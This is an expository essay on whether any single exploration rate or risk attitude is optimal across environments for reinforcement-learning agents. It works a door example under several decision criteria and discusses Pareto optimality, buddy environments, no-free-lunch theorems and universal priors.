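# Whether the Best Risk Attitude and Level of Exploration for an Agent Depend on Its Environment

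## What is a disposition, and what would make one setting the best?

An artificial agent is a program that repeatedly observes its surroundings, acts on them and receives a numerical reward. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains programs by reward, has faced a trade-off since it began. An agent that always takes the action that looks best so far may never find a better one, while an agent that keeps trying unfamiliar actions gives up reward it already knows how to collect. Danger adds another trade-off, since some actions can earn far more than the safe alternative or can end the run. Designers usually handle both trade-offs with a few adjustable numbers that control how much the agent explores and how much risk it takes. The question is whether one value of such a number is best in every environment or the best value changes with the environment, and if so, how.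 Statisticians, economists, biologists and computer scientists have all worked on versions of this question, and they have not always meant the same thing by "best".

### Policies and their value

The environment is whatever takes the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. The policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action, given everything it has seen so far. Alexander, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence*, write both as functions of the history, meaning the full sequence of observations, rewards and actions up to that point. The policy turns a history into a probability for each possible action. The environment turns a history into a probability for each possible next observation and reward. Run the two together and every possible history has a definite probability. Multiply the total reward in each history by that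 probability, add up the results, and the sum is the value of the policy in that environment: the total reward it can expect there. (Alexander and colleagues call the first function an "agent" and keep "policy" for a rule that looks only at the latest observation. The broader sense is the useful one for exploration, because a rule without memory cannot learn from what it tries.)

Designers sometimes add a reward of their own inside the agent, called an intrinsic reward. To allow for this, *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh et al., 2010) divides the usual environment into an external part and an internal part, and all reward comes from the internal part. An intrinsic reward can change what the agent does, but it does not count towards the agent's value, which is the score the designer cares about.

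### A disposition as a number

A disposition is a stable tendency, such as curiosity, and the simplest way to model it is as a number c in the agent's policy. Each setting of c gives a different policy, and these policies form a family. The simplest example is the epsilon-greedy rule. With epsilon at 0.1, the agent picks an action at random one time in ten and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated payoff. With epsilon at zero, it always takes the action with the highest estimate. The textbook section *Exploration and Exploitation* notes that the rule's random choices are as likely to be hopeless actions as promising ones, and describes a "temperature" as an alternative. If one action's estimated payoff is two points below another's, an agent with a temperature of 1 chooses it about 14% as often. The higher the temperature, the closer the agent comes to choosing the two equally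 often.

Curiosity often takes the form of a novelty bonus. The agent learns from the outside reward plus c times some measure of how unfamiliar a situation is, where c is the weight on novelty. Risk attitude comes from the curvature of the agent's utility function, which gives how much each total reward is worth to the agent.

A large language model's disposition has to be measured, because nobody set it as a number. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) fits a utility function to a model's choices among gambles. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) plants useful solutions in the environments of language-model agents, then counts separately how often the agents find them and how often they act on them. Even under the most favourable conditions, in most runs the agents ignored the solutions they had found. Restricting the agents to a plain command line roughly doubled the rate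 at which they used what they found, and narrow fine-tuning lowered it. For these systems, a "setting" may therefore belong to the model together with its tools and instructions, which is a reason to be careful in applying results about epsilon to them.

### What "uniformly best" would mean

Write V(c, μ) for the value, in environment μ, of the policy with setting c. A setting c* is uniformly best over a collection of environments if

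V(c*, μ) ≥ V(c, μ) for every setting c and every environment μ in the collection.

This asks for a lot. Each environment may well have a best setting of its own, but a uniformly best setting has to be the same one every time. It also depends on the collection: if every environment in it rewards curiosity, maximal curiosity may be uniformly best, and nothing much follows. The definition needs a fixed score as well. Gruaz et al. (2024), in *Merits of Curiosity*, simulated agents with six kinds of intrinsic reward, including novelty, surprise and information gain, and judged them by three different objectives. The ranking depended heavily both on the structure of the environment and on the objective. (A combination of novelty and information gain came close to the best throughout, so dependence on the environment need not mean that every choice is a gamble.)

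An agent can keep the same setting and still behave differently in different environments. An epsilon-greedy agent with a fixed epsilon will end up favouring different machines when it plays two different sets of slot machines, because its estimates differ. Epsilon can also fall over time. If the designer fixes the rate in advance, the schedule is a setting with more than one number in it. An agent can also adjust its own curiosity in response to what it observes, as an algorithm that MIT News described in 2022 does, but it still follows one policy with settings of its own. A later section covers self-tuning agents.

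### One door, two environments

For example, suppose an agent has 10 steps. On the first step, it opens a door with probability c, for no immediate reward. Otherwise, it takes a safe path that gives a reward of 1 per step. In environment A, the door leads to a place that gives a reward of 3 per step for the other 9 steps. In environment B, opening the door ends the run with no reward. The number c is a disposition that combines curiosity and courage.

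If the agent opens the door in A it collects 27, and if it stays on the safe path it collects 10. Its value in A is therefore

27c + 10(1 − c) = 10 + 17c.

In B the door brings 0 and the safe path brings 10, so the value is

0c + 10(1 − c) = 10 − 10c.

The best setting is c = 1 in A and c = 0 in B. Alexander and colleagues prove that if an agent picks one of several policies at random at the start and sticks with it, its value is the weighted average of those policies' values. This is why both formulas are linear in c.

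The conflict arises because A and B look identical at step one. If a sign on the door showed which environment this was, the policy "open only if the sign shows A" would earn 27 in A and 10 in B, the most any policy could earn in each. Without the sign, the only way to find out is to open the door, and in B that loses everything.

### Four criteria, and how they disagree

No setting of c is **best everywhere**, because raising c helps in A and hurts in B. Every c from 0 to 1 is therefore Pareto optimal, meaning that no other setting does at least as well in both environments and better in one. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves a similar result for all policies across a very broad class of environments, which the next section discusses.

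**Best on average.** Suppose the designer gives environment A probability p. The average value is

p(10 + 17c) + (1 − p)(10 − 10c) = 10 + (27p − 10)c.

This rises with c if p is above 10/27, about 0.37, and falls if p is below it. The best setting is therefore c = 1 in the first case and c = 0 in the second, and at exactly 10/27 all settings tie. A designer who averages will have the agent open the door even when A is somewhat less likely than B, because opening it can gain 17 but lose only 10. An average never singles out a setting in between, and this is true well beyond this example. Alexander and colleagues show that any policy that strictly beats all nearby policies on a weighted average of environments must be deterministic, because a mixture of two policies cannot do better on that average than both of them.

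The drawbacks of averaging are that it needs a probability for A, which the designer may have no good way to get, and that it gives little weight to rare cases. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies a simulated mouse that should find cheese in a maze. In training, the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. A policy that heads for the corner and ignores the cheese is therefore almost optimal on average, but it fails when the cheese is somewhere else.

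The **best worst case** criterion is the maximin rule, which *The Mighty Maximin and worst-case analysis* credits to the mathematician Abraham Wald, who adapted it from von Neumann's theory of games. The designer chooses c to make the lower of the two values as high as possible. The lower value is always 10 − 10c, so the best choice is c = 0, which guarantees 10. Probabilities play no part, so the door would stay shut even if environment A were a thousand times more likely than B.

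Maximin also breaks down when there is an environment in which the agent gets no reward whatever it does. If we add such an environment, C, the worst value is 0 for every c, so maximin ranks bold and cautious settings equally. This happens in practice. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained the mouse against an adversary that searched for mazes with low reward. In most of their runs, the mouse could not reach the cheese in around 80% of the mazes the adversary had collected, compared with about 18% of the ordinary mazes. The resulting policies did badly everywhere. The researchers think this was probably because the mouse hardly ever received a reward to learn from.

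**Least regret.** Regret is the reward lost compared with the best policy for the environment the agent is actually in. *Logarithmic Regret of Exploration in Average Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2025) uses essentially the same notion for agents that learn over many steps: the total that the best policy would have collected, minus what the learner did collect. The minimax-regret rule, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues trace to Leonard Savage in 1951, makes the largest regret as small as possible. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) give the recipe for a table of payoffs: in each column, subtract every entry from the best entry. For the door, that gives

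regret in A = 27 − (10 + 17c) = 17(1 − c)

regret in B = 10 − (10 − 10c) = 10c.

Regret is 17(1 − c) in one environment and 10c in the other. The first falls as c increases and the second rises, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at c = 17/27, or about 0.63. Regret is then about 6.3 in either environment.

| Setting c | Value in A | Value in B | Average if A and B are equally likely | Worst value | Worst regret |
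|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 17 |
| 17/27 | 20.7 | 3.7 | 12.2 | 3.7 | 6.3 |
| 1 | 27 | 0 | 13.5 | 0 | 10 |

Hopeless environments do not affect this rule. In C every policy has zero regret, so C drops out of the calculation, as *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) argues for agents that must work with unfamiliar partners. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove a guarantee that a policy within a small margin of the least possible worst-case regret is within the same margin of optimal on any mix of mazes. But their main result assumes that the policy can see which maze it is in, so that zero regret is achievable. The door agent cannot see which environment it is in, and it cannot get its worst-case regret below 6.3. For agents that see only part of the situation, the guarantee has to allow for this unavoidable regret.

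The figure 17/27 also depends on letting the agent randomize and on the size of the prize in A. If the designer must choose between always opening and never opening, always opening has the least regret, since 10 is less than 17. The 6.3 is an average over the agent's coin toss, and no single run loses that amount. If the place behind the door in A paid 30 per step instead of 3, the answer would rise to 26/27, however improbable A was. Under maximin the designer guards against the worst place the agent could be, and under minimax regret against missing the biggest prize, in both cases without considering how likely these are.

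Another rule, listed in the TU Delft slides, is Leonid Hurwicz's, which weights the best and worst cases using a "coefficient of optimism". Under this rule, the agent should open the door when the coefficient exceeds 10/27, the same threshold as before, with optimism in place of probability. *Games Against Nature* (Milnor, 1951) studied such rules through axioms, the conditions a sensible rule might be expected to satisfy. Facts about the two environments don't determine which rule a designer should use, so a claim that some level of courage is "optimal" is incomplete without the rule and, if the rule uses an average, the probabilities.

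### Risk attitude

Risk attitude is how much an agent prefers or avoids spread in outcomes when the average is the same. For example, a coin toss that pays 20 or nothing has the same average as a sure 10. We assume the agent maximises average utility rather than average reward.

If utility is the square root of reward, the sure 10 has a utility of 3.16 and the toss has an expected utility of half of 4.47, or 2.24. The agent takes the sure 10, and would prefer any sure amount above 5 to the toss. The square root is concave, so each extra unit of reward adds less utility than the one before. The agent is risk-averse because going from 10 to 20 adds less utility than going from 10 to 0 takes away. If utility is the square of reward, the sure 10 has a utility of 100 and the toss has an expected utility of 200. This curve is convex, so each extra unit adds more utility than the last, and the agent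 would choose the toss even over a sure 14. If utility is linear in reward, the agent is risk-neutral and indifferent between the sure 10 and the toss.

The curvature of an agent's utility function changes how probable A must be before the agent opens the door. A risk-neutral agent opens it when A has probability above 0.37. An agent with square-root utility over the run's total reward opens it only above 0.61, and one with squared utility opens it above 0.14. At even odds, the square-root agent therefore stays on the safe path and gives up 3.5 units of expected reward. By the standard of value, when the probabilities are known and there is only one decision, curvature in either direction can lower expected reward but never raise it, so any argument for curvature must rely on something this example leaves out.

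*Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (Simeone, 2026) instead defines a risk-averse agent as one that maximises the reward it can count on with some high probability, say 95%. Such an agent opens the door only if A is at least 95% likely. As the required probability approaches certainty, the rule becomes maximin over the cases the agent thinks possible. "Cautious" can therefore refer to the shape of a utility curve or to a choice of criterion, and the two do not always lead to the same choice.

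Recent work on language models treats risk attitude as a single number. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, train with an exponential utility whose parameter, beta, is negative for risk aversion, near zero for neutrality and positive for risk seeking. As beta grows, the objective moves from the average reward towards the best reward available. They illustrate this with a choice among 100 options, each with a fixed payoff, and an agent that initially strongly favours an option worth 0.6 when another is worth 1.0. The agent stayed at 0.6 unless beta was at least 4, and very large values slowed its progress to 1.0. Because every payoff was fixed, a preference for variable payoffs cannot explain the gain. The higher beta gave more weight to rare successes during learning, which worked as a form of exploration.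 The useful range of beta presumably depends on how bad the starting point is.

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *CurveRL* that no single utility function could dominate the rest in this kind of training. They place three common training methods along a range of risk preferences, according to how much weight each gives to a problem the model seldom solves. For a problem it solves one time in ten, the weights are 1, 3.3 and 10. Their argument rests more on experience than on proof. Decades of research on risk-sensitive learning have not settled on one measure of risk, and the choice has always depended on the designer's aims. They recommend their own method's logarithmic utility only to designers who care most about hard problems.

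## Can one setting be best in every environment?

No setting can be best in every environment if the collection of environments is broad enough. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter consider roughly every environment that a computer program could simulate, including those with random events. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and later rewards count for less, so that the total stays finite. They prove that every policy is Pareto optimal in this collection, even one that repeats a single action forever or one that minimizes reward.

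### Buddy environments

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose some policy P is not Pareto optimal. Then some other policy R does at least as well as P in every environment and better in at least one.

1. Since P and R earn different amounts somewhere, they cannot always act alike. Take the shortest history after which they choose different actions.
2. Build a new environment that plays back the observations and rewards of that history, whatever the agent does. P and R act identically up to this point, so they collect the same rewards.
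3. At the next step, P and R choose different actions. If the agent takes P's action, the environment pays 1 on every step from then on. If the agent takes any other action, it pays 0 on every step from then on.
4. P therefore earns more than R in this environment, which contradicts the assumption that R does at least as well everywhere.

Leike and Hutter call these "buddy environments", because in each one P does better than a rival. A rival that departs from P at a different point may need a different buddy. The buddy always belongs to the collection, even if no computer could run P, because a program for the buddy only has to store one finite history and one action. The buddy also has only finitely many internal states, so restricting the collection to environments with finitely many states doesn't avoid the result, as long as the agent may be unable to see which state it is in.

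With a small change, the argument also works for policies that choose at random. After the shortest history where P and R give some action different probabilities, there is an action that P is more likely to take than R. The buddy now gives a reward only if the agent has acted as in that history and then takes this action. P and R are equally likely to reach that point, so P is more likely to get the reward. For example, if P opens a door with probability 0.6 and R opens it with probability 0.5, and the only reward is 10 for opening the door, P's expected reward is 6 and R's is 5.

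This theorem changed the significance of an older result. In 2002, Hutter proved in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* that a Bayesian agent is Pareto optimal. This agent gives every environment in the collection a positive weight and follows the policy with the highest weighted average value. A rival that did at least as well in every environment and better in one would have a higher weighted average, because all the weights are positive. No such rival exists, because the Bayesian agent already has the highest possible average. The proof needs no assumptions about the collection, and Hutter described Pareto optimality only as a necessary condition for an agent that aims to be optimal.

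Hutter's proof is still correct, but in the collection of all computable environments it gives no reason to prefer the Bayesian agent, because an agent that does nothing is also Pareto optimal. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still lists Pareto optimality among the "nice properties" of the universal Bayesian agent. The property is informative only in smaller collections where some policies are dominated, meaning that another policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter's proof guarantees that the Bayesian agent is not dominated in those collections.

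### From policies to traits

Each setting of a disposition is a policy, so the theorem covers settings too. The buddy construction gives a stronger conclusion. If two settings lead to different behaviour after some history that both agents can reach, each does better than the other in its own buddy environment. A setting that was best in every environment would never do worse than another, so there can't be one unless all the settings behave identically.

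For a simple example involving exploration, suppose an agent has two slot machines and 101 pulls. It starts with an estimate of zero for both machines, and its first pull pays 0.5, whichever machine it tries. A greedy agent, with epsilon at zero, then pulls the same machine again. An agent with epsilon at 0.1 picks a machine at random a tenth of the time, so it switches with probability 0.05. In one environment, switching on the second pull makes all 100 remaining pulls pay 1 each, while staying makes them all pay 0. The exploring agent averages 5.5 in total there, and the greedy agent gets 0.5. In another environment, the payoffs for switching and staying are reversed, so the greedy agent gets 100.5 and the exploring agent averages 95.5. The first pull pays the same in both environments, so the agent can't use it to tell which one it is in.

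Two agents with different risk attitudes behave differently only if they face a gamble that just one of them would accept. At the door described in the previous section, a risk-neutral agent and an agent with square-root utility act identically if both assign environment A a probability of 0.2, or if both assign it 0.8. At a probability of 0.5, only the risk-neutral agent opens the door, so A is a buddy of the risk-neutral agent and B is a buddy of the cautious one.

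*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) shows that buddies need not be rare, and that most environments need not favour one kind of behaviour. In its setting, the goal is fixed, and an environment is a table of the probabilities with which each action moves the agent from one state to another. If all such tables are equally likely, every policy is the unique best one in an equal share of environments. For any two policies, swapping the effects of their chosen actions in the states where they differ turns every environment in which the first is best into one in which the second is best. The swap doesn't change the total volume of these environments, so the two shares must be equal. With three states and two actions in each, for example, there are eight policies, and each is best in an eighth of the environments.

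The swap works because nothing connects an action's name to its effects. The effects that "stay on the path" has in one environment are just as likely to belong to "open the door" in another, so a habit of opening doors can't have an advantage. This is a strong assumption, because effects in the world are not shuffled like this, and a designer usually knows something about what opening doors tends to do. The result therefore shows how little can be said about a trait without such knowledge, and it is weak evidence about any environment a designer has in mind.

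### Which traits can an environment favour?

A trait usually describes a group of policies, such as all those that open the door more than half the time. Alexander and colleagues work out when there is a single environment in which every policy in a group outperforms every policy outside the group.

Their answer relies on mixtures, the agents of the previous section that pick one policy at random at the start and stick with it. A policy that depends only on the history cannot store the result of that draw, but Alexander and colleagues show that it can still behave in exactly the same way. After each history, it reweights the original policies by how likely each would have been to take the actions so far. Suppose we mix "open every door" and "open no door" in equal parts. The mixture opens the first door with probability 0.5. If it does, it then opens the second with certainty instead of tossing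 a new coin, because only "open every door" could have opened the first.

The theorem uses three definitions, which apply to any set of policies:

- The set is **separable** if, in some environment, every policy in the set has a higher value than every policy outside it, or every policy in the set has a lower value.
- The set is **discernable** if, in some environment, no policy in the set has exactly the same value as a policy outside it.
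- The set is **closed under mixtures** if every mixture of policies in the set is also in the set.

Alexander and colleagues prove that a set of policies is separable exactly when it is discernable and both the set and its complement (all the policies outside it) are closed under mixtures.

Suppose first that the set is separable, and that in some environment every member scores above every non-member. The set is then clearly discernable. A mixture's value is the weighted average of its policies' values, so a mixture of members also scores above every non-member and must itself be a member. Likewise, a mixture of non-members scores below every member and must be a non-member. The same argument applies if every member scores below every non-member.

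For the other direction, suppose both groups are closed under mixtures, and take an environment in which no member ties with a non-member. If some members scored above some non-members and some scored below, then some mixture of two members would have the same score as some mixture of two non-members. Since the first mixture is a member and the second is a non-member, they would tie, which we ruled out. So one group scores entirely above the other.

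The door example has a single choice, so a policy is described by c, its probability of opening the door, and a mixture's c is the weighted average of the c's in it. One set of policies contains those that open the door with probability above one half. An average of numbers above one half is above one half, and an average of numbers at or below one half is at or below it, so both the set and its complement are closed under mixtures. The set is also discernable, because the value in environment A is 10 + 17c, which is different for every c. The theorem then implies that the set is separable, which we can check directly. In A, every policy in the set earns more than 18.5 and every other policy earns at most 18.5. In B, every policy in the set earns less than 5 and the others earn at least 5.

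The policies that open the door with probability between 0.4 and 0.6 also form a discernable set, since A still gives every c a different value. But the set isn't separable, because its complement isn't closed under mixtures. Both c = 0 and c = 1 lie outside the set, and mixing them equally gives c = 0.5, which lies inside it. No environment therefore ranks all of these policies above all the others or below all the others. In A, for example, they earn between 16.8 and 20.2, while c = 0 earns 10 and c = 1 earns 27.

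Alexander and colleagues suggest using the theorem to find out what rewards can and cannot encourage. For a single choice, a designer can write a reward under which every policy above some level of boldness beats every policy below it. But no reward makes every policy within a moderate band of boldness beat every policy outside it.

A moderate setting can still be the best one available. Suppose there are two doors in a row, and the agent gets a prize of 1 if it opens exactly one of them. If the agent opens each door independently with probability c, its expected prize is 2c(1 − c). This is 0.18 at c = 0.1, reaches its unique maximum of 0.5 at c = 0.5, and is zero at c = 0 and c = 1. An equal mixture of c = 0 and c = 1 also earns nothing, because it opens both doors or neither. An agent that could treat the doors differently would earn the full prize every time by opening the first and leaving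 the second shut. The moderate setting is best here only because the designer has limited the agent to a single value of c for both doors.

### Smaller collections

The obvious objection to the argument from buddies is that they are artificial. A buddy environment makes all future reward depend on one action, only because a particular policy would take that action. The designer of an agent that sorts parcels or trades electricity can leave such environments out, and one setting may well be best in all the environments that remain.

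Consider a collection of door environments that differ only in the reward r that the place behind the door pays per step. The agent spends 9 steps there if it opens the door, and earns 10 in total if it doesn't, so its value is

9rc + 10(1 − c) = 10 + (9r − 10)c.

If r is at least 10/9 in every environment in the collection, and higher in at least one, then c = 1 is uniformly best. Every other setting never does better than c = 1 and does worse in at least one environment, so none of them is Pareto optimal. Adding one environment with r below 10/9 makes every setting Pareto optimal, as with A and B.

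A purely greedy agent can also be best in every environment. Suppose the collection contains only slot machines that display their exact, fixed payoffs, and the agent's estimates match the displays. If one machine pays 1 and another pays 0, an epsilon-greedy agent earns 1 − ε/2 per pull on average. Whatever the payoffs are, random pulls can never increase the reward, so ε = 0 is best throughout. This no longer holds once the collection includes machines whose displays are wrong in a way that only a random pull would reveal.

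So whether a trait has a uniformly best setting depends on whether its settings rank in opposite orders in any two environments in the collection. One such pair rules out a best setting, however unlikely either environment is. This makes the standard very strict, and a designer could reasonably ask for less, such as a policy that gets close to the best possible value in every environment if it runs for long enough.

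Hutter shows that an agent can achieve this weaker aim in a large and useful collection of environments. Each has finitely many states, the agent sees the current state, and the next state depends only on the current one and the latest action. Some policy must also be able to visit every state again and again. An agent with a horizon of m steps can then act at random for about m^(2/3) steps, estimate what each action does, and follow the best plan for those estimates. The random phase lowers the average reward per step in proportion to its share of the run. Errors in the estimates lower it in proportion to one over the square root of the number of random steps. With m^(2/3) random steps, both losses shrink at the same rate as m grows, and the average shortfall per step is at most a constant times m^(−1/3). The agent would take about 100 random steps for a horizon of 1,000, and about 10,000,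 or 1% of the run, for a horizon of a million. Hutter also proves that whenever some policy approaches the best average reward in every environment of a collection, the Bayesian agent does too.

This comes close to a universal rule for exploration, because the length of the random phase depends on the horizon and not on the environment. But the constant depends on the environment and can be very large. For example, an environment might have ten rooms in a row, with two actions in each. One action leads to the next room and the other leads back to the start, except in the last room, where both lead back to the start. An agent acting at random needs nine correct choices in a row to reach the last room, which takes about 1,000 steps on average. With a horizon of 1,000 and 100 random steps, it will probably never see that room. With a horizon of a million, it will see the room about ten times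 during the random phase. If there were only two rooms, a few random steps would be enough. So at any fixed horizon, the best amount of exploration still varies between environments, even among those where every mistake can be undone.

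## Does averaging over environments pick out a best setting?

An average over environments gives each setting a single score, so it can rank settings even when each is best in some environment. The ranking depends on how much weight each environment gets. If a designer who knows nothing about the environments weights them all equally, every setting can end up with the same score.

### Equal weights

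This result comes from the study of search. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, consider a finite set of points, each with a hidden value from a finite list. A search method picks a point, sees its value, and uses everything it has seen to pick another point that it hasn't tried. Its score can depend on the values it has seen, such as the highest of them, but on nothing else. A problem f is one way of assigning values to the points. For any two methods a and b, any number of tries m and any sequence of values d, they prove that

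Σ P(d | f, m, a) = Σ P(d | f, m, b),

where both sums run over every possible problem f. If all problems are equally likely, the two methods therefore have the same chance of seeing any given sequence of values, and the same average score.

Suppose there are three boxes, each containing 0 or 1, so there are eight ways to fill them. If a method opens the first box and it contains a 1, four of the eight remain possible. The second box contains a 1 in two of these, and so does the third. The same is true if the first box contains a 0. The contents of the first box therefore don't help in choosing which box to open next, so the method's rule for choosing makes no difference. For the same reason, a method that always moves towards higher values finds the highest point no sooner, on average, than one that always moves towards lower values. The theorem also covers methods that choose at random.

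Unlike a search method, an agent can go back to something good. Suppose each of two slot machines always pays 0 or always pays 1, with all four combinations equally likely, and the agent has two pulls. It earns 1.25 on average if it stays with a machine that pays 1 and leaves one that pays 0, but only 1 on average if it always switches. Some policies therefore do better than others even when all environments have equal weight, because a machine's past payoffs reveal its future ones.

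To get the same result for agents, we also have to include environments whose payoffs change. Suppose that for every possible history and action, a separate fair coin toss decides whether the next reward is 0 or 1. This gives equal weight to every way of attaching rewards to histories. Every policy then has an expected reward of one half per step, whatever has happened so far, so neither its risk attitude nor how much it explores affects the average.

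Few designers would expect to face such a collection. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, show that all search methods tie over a finite set of problems exactly when the problems are equally likely and rearranging any problem's values among its points always produces another problem in the set. Only a negligible fraction of possible sets meet the rearrangement condition, and Igel and Toussaint think sets that arise in practice are unlikely to. Heights on a map, for example, are usually similar at neighbouring points, and rearranging them would remove that similarity. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) finds that no-free-lunch theorems do not hold for functions of a real number, except in a few extreme cases.

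Wolpert and Macready also average over all possible ways of weighting the problems, and the methods tie again. So a designer has to know how the weights differ, not just that they do, and choose a method that suits them. Wolpert and Macready therefore warn against generalizing from tests of a method, with a particular parameter setting, on a few sample problems.

The same difficulty affects the usual way of choosing a setting, which is to try several and keep the one that does best. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, compares two scientists who test the same learning methods on held-out data. One then uses the method that did best, and the other uses the method that did worst. Averaged over all the patterns that could have produced the data, the two are equally accurate on new cases. Wolpert doesn't recommend choosing the worst performer, but points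 out that choosing the best one relies on an assumption about how the problems relate to the methods being tested, and that no one has stated this assumption formally.

Methods with equal averages can also differ on other criteria. One method might beat another by 10 on a single problem and lose to it by 1 on ten problems. Their averages are the same, but a designer who wants the smallest worst-case regret would prefer the first. Wolpert and Macready say that little is known about such differences.

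### More weight for simple environments

One alternative is to give more weight to environments that are simpler to describe. In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure of intelligence based on this idea. The Legg-Hutter intelligence of a policy π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ, and V(π, μ) is the policy's value in μ. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates μ on some fixed reference machine, which in effect means in some fixed programming language. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes 20 bits to describe gets about a thousandth of the weight of one that takes 10. AIXI is the agent that maximises this sum. No computer can run it exactly, although *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* shows that computable policies can score as close to it as we like, by memorizing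 what AIXI would do for long enough.

This kind of average does pick out best settings, but a one-bit difference in program length can change which setting is best. In the earlier door example, opening the door is better on average if environment A has a probability above 0.37. If the programs describing A and B are equally long, each environment has probability one half and the agent should open the door. If A's program is one bit longer, A gets half the weight of B, so its probability is one third and the agent should keep the door shut.

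Weighting by simplicity also gives some search methods an advantage over others, but in one sense the advantage is small. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016), in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, return to the search problem and weight each assignment of values in proportion to 2 to the power of minus its description length. They first prove that the methods no longer tie, provided there are enough points to search. Suppose one point has the value 1 and all the others have 0. If the 1 is at the first point, the description is short however many points there are. If it is at a point in the middle with no simple description, more text is needed to specify its position. Shuffling the values can therefore change the weight, and methods do better on average by looking in easily described places first.

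Everitt and colleagues then show that the number of tries needed to find the highest value still grows in proportion to the number of points, whatever the method. They attribute this to problems like the one above, which they call needles in a haystack. With a million points, specifying the needle's position takes only about 20 bits, whereas specifying a typical random assignment of zeros and ones takes about a million. Needle problems therefore keep a substantial share of the weight. But they are as hard as any search could be, because every failed try returns a 0 and gives no clue about where to look next. If all positions are equally likely, any method needs about 500,000 tries on average.

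A second argument applies to any method a computer can run. A short program can simulate the method on every problem and output the problem on which the method does worst. This problem's description is only slightly longer than the method's, so the problem's weight doesn't shrink as the number of points grows.

These results limit how fast the advantage can grow, but they don't show that it is negligible in practice. The guaranteed minimum number of evaluations is some constant times the number of points, and Everitt and colleagues estimate that for a method with a 100-bit description, their second argument gives a constant of around 2^(−100). They call this mainly of theoretical importance. The more useful lesson for exploration is that a simple environment can be hard to explore. Preferring simple explanations works well for prediction, where the predictor sees the right answer even after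 a wrong guess. A searcher sees only the points it tries, and has to choose between points that are informative and points that are likely to be good.

### The choice of language

The weights 2^(−K) depend on the reference machine, because the same environment can have a short description in one programming language and a long one in another. This does little harm for prediction, since changing the machine changes both the description lengths and the number of wrong predictions by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter show that nothing similar holds for agents.

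Their main example is the **dogmatic prior**. A prior is the set of weights an agent gives to environments before it has any evidence. Choose any computable policy P and a small threshold ε, and scale values so that they lie between 0 and 1. Now build a prior from two parts:

- A weight of 1/2 goes to a dogmatic environment. As long as the agent follows P, this behaves exactly as the ordinary mixture of all computable environments would. Once the agent departs from P, it pays zero reward forever.
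- A weight of ε/2 goes to the ordinary mixture itself, so every computable environment still has some positive weight.

Suppose ε is 0.01. The weights are 0.5 and 0.005, so the agent assigns the ordinary mixture a probability of 0.005/0.505, or just under 0.01. If it departs from P, it expects no reward from the dogmatic environment and at most 1 from the ordinary mixture, so its overall expected reward is below 0.01. If it follows P, it expects the same reward from both. AIXI with this prior therefore follows P as long as P's expected future reward is above 0.01, even if another policy would earn nearly 1.

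Experience can't correct the mistake. While the agent follows P, both parts of the prior predict the same observations, so nothing it sees changes their relative weight. It could learn that the threat was empty only by departing from P, which it never does. The agent still makes the best trade-off between exploration and immediate reward according to its prior, and that trade-off is not to explore at all.

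P can be any computable policy, so it can have any disposition a designer might build into an agent. If P always pulls the first slot machine, AIXI will stay on that machine as long as it pays something. If P predicts only every third digit of a binary sequence correctly, AIXI will do the same, although random guessing would get half the digits right. The threat has no effect on an agent that cares only about its next reward, because it has only that one reward to lose.

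Intelligence scores therefore depend heavily on the choice of machine. If one machine defines the score and another defines AIXI's prior, AIXI's score can be as close as we like to the lowest possible. For any computable policy, including one that does nothing, some machine gives a score as close as we like to the maximum. If the agent has a fixed, finite lifetime, there is also a machine that gives all policies the same score, because it scrambles the agent's actions with random digits so that no action has a predictable effect.

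It is hard to say what would make a machine natural, which weakens the objection that these machines are contrived and that any reasonable programming language would give sensible weights. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines are unnatural. One proposal is to require that the new machine and some standard machine can each simulate the other with a short program. With a threshold of 0.01, the dogmatic machine can simulate the standard one with a program of only 7 bits. The standard machine needs a program that describes P to simulate the dogmatic one, but P may be very simple. The proposal also requires choosing a standard machine, which raises the same problem again. Leike and Hutter also report that Markus Müller tried in 2010 to define a natural machine by looking at how easily machines simulate one another, but failed because the average he needed doesn't exist.

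If rewards can be negative, Alexander and colleagues suggest requiring that a policy's score change sign when the policy treats every reward as a punishment and every punishment as a reward. They prove that this symmetry condition is equivalent to giving a score of zero to every policy that behaves the same way when rewards and punishments are swapped. Always opening doors and never opening them would then both score zero, since neither responds to reward. The condition rules out some biased scores, but Alexander and colleagues offer it only as one desirable property and don't claim that it leaves a single acceptable machine.

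### An average is itself an environment

Calling a setting best "across environments" can amount to calling it best in one particular environment. Alexander and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, there is a single environment in which every policy's value equals its weighted average score across the environments. The weights must add up to 1, and in every environment with positive weight, every policy's expected total reward must always stay within the range from −1 to 1.

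Environments can be mixed in the same way as the agents in the previous section. The new environment behaves throughout like one of the original environments, chosen at random at the start with probabilities equal to the weights. For example, the door could lead to environment A with probability p and to environment B otherwise. The agent's value is then the average worked out earlier, 10 + (27p − 10)c.

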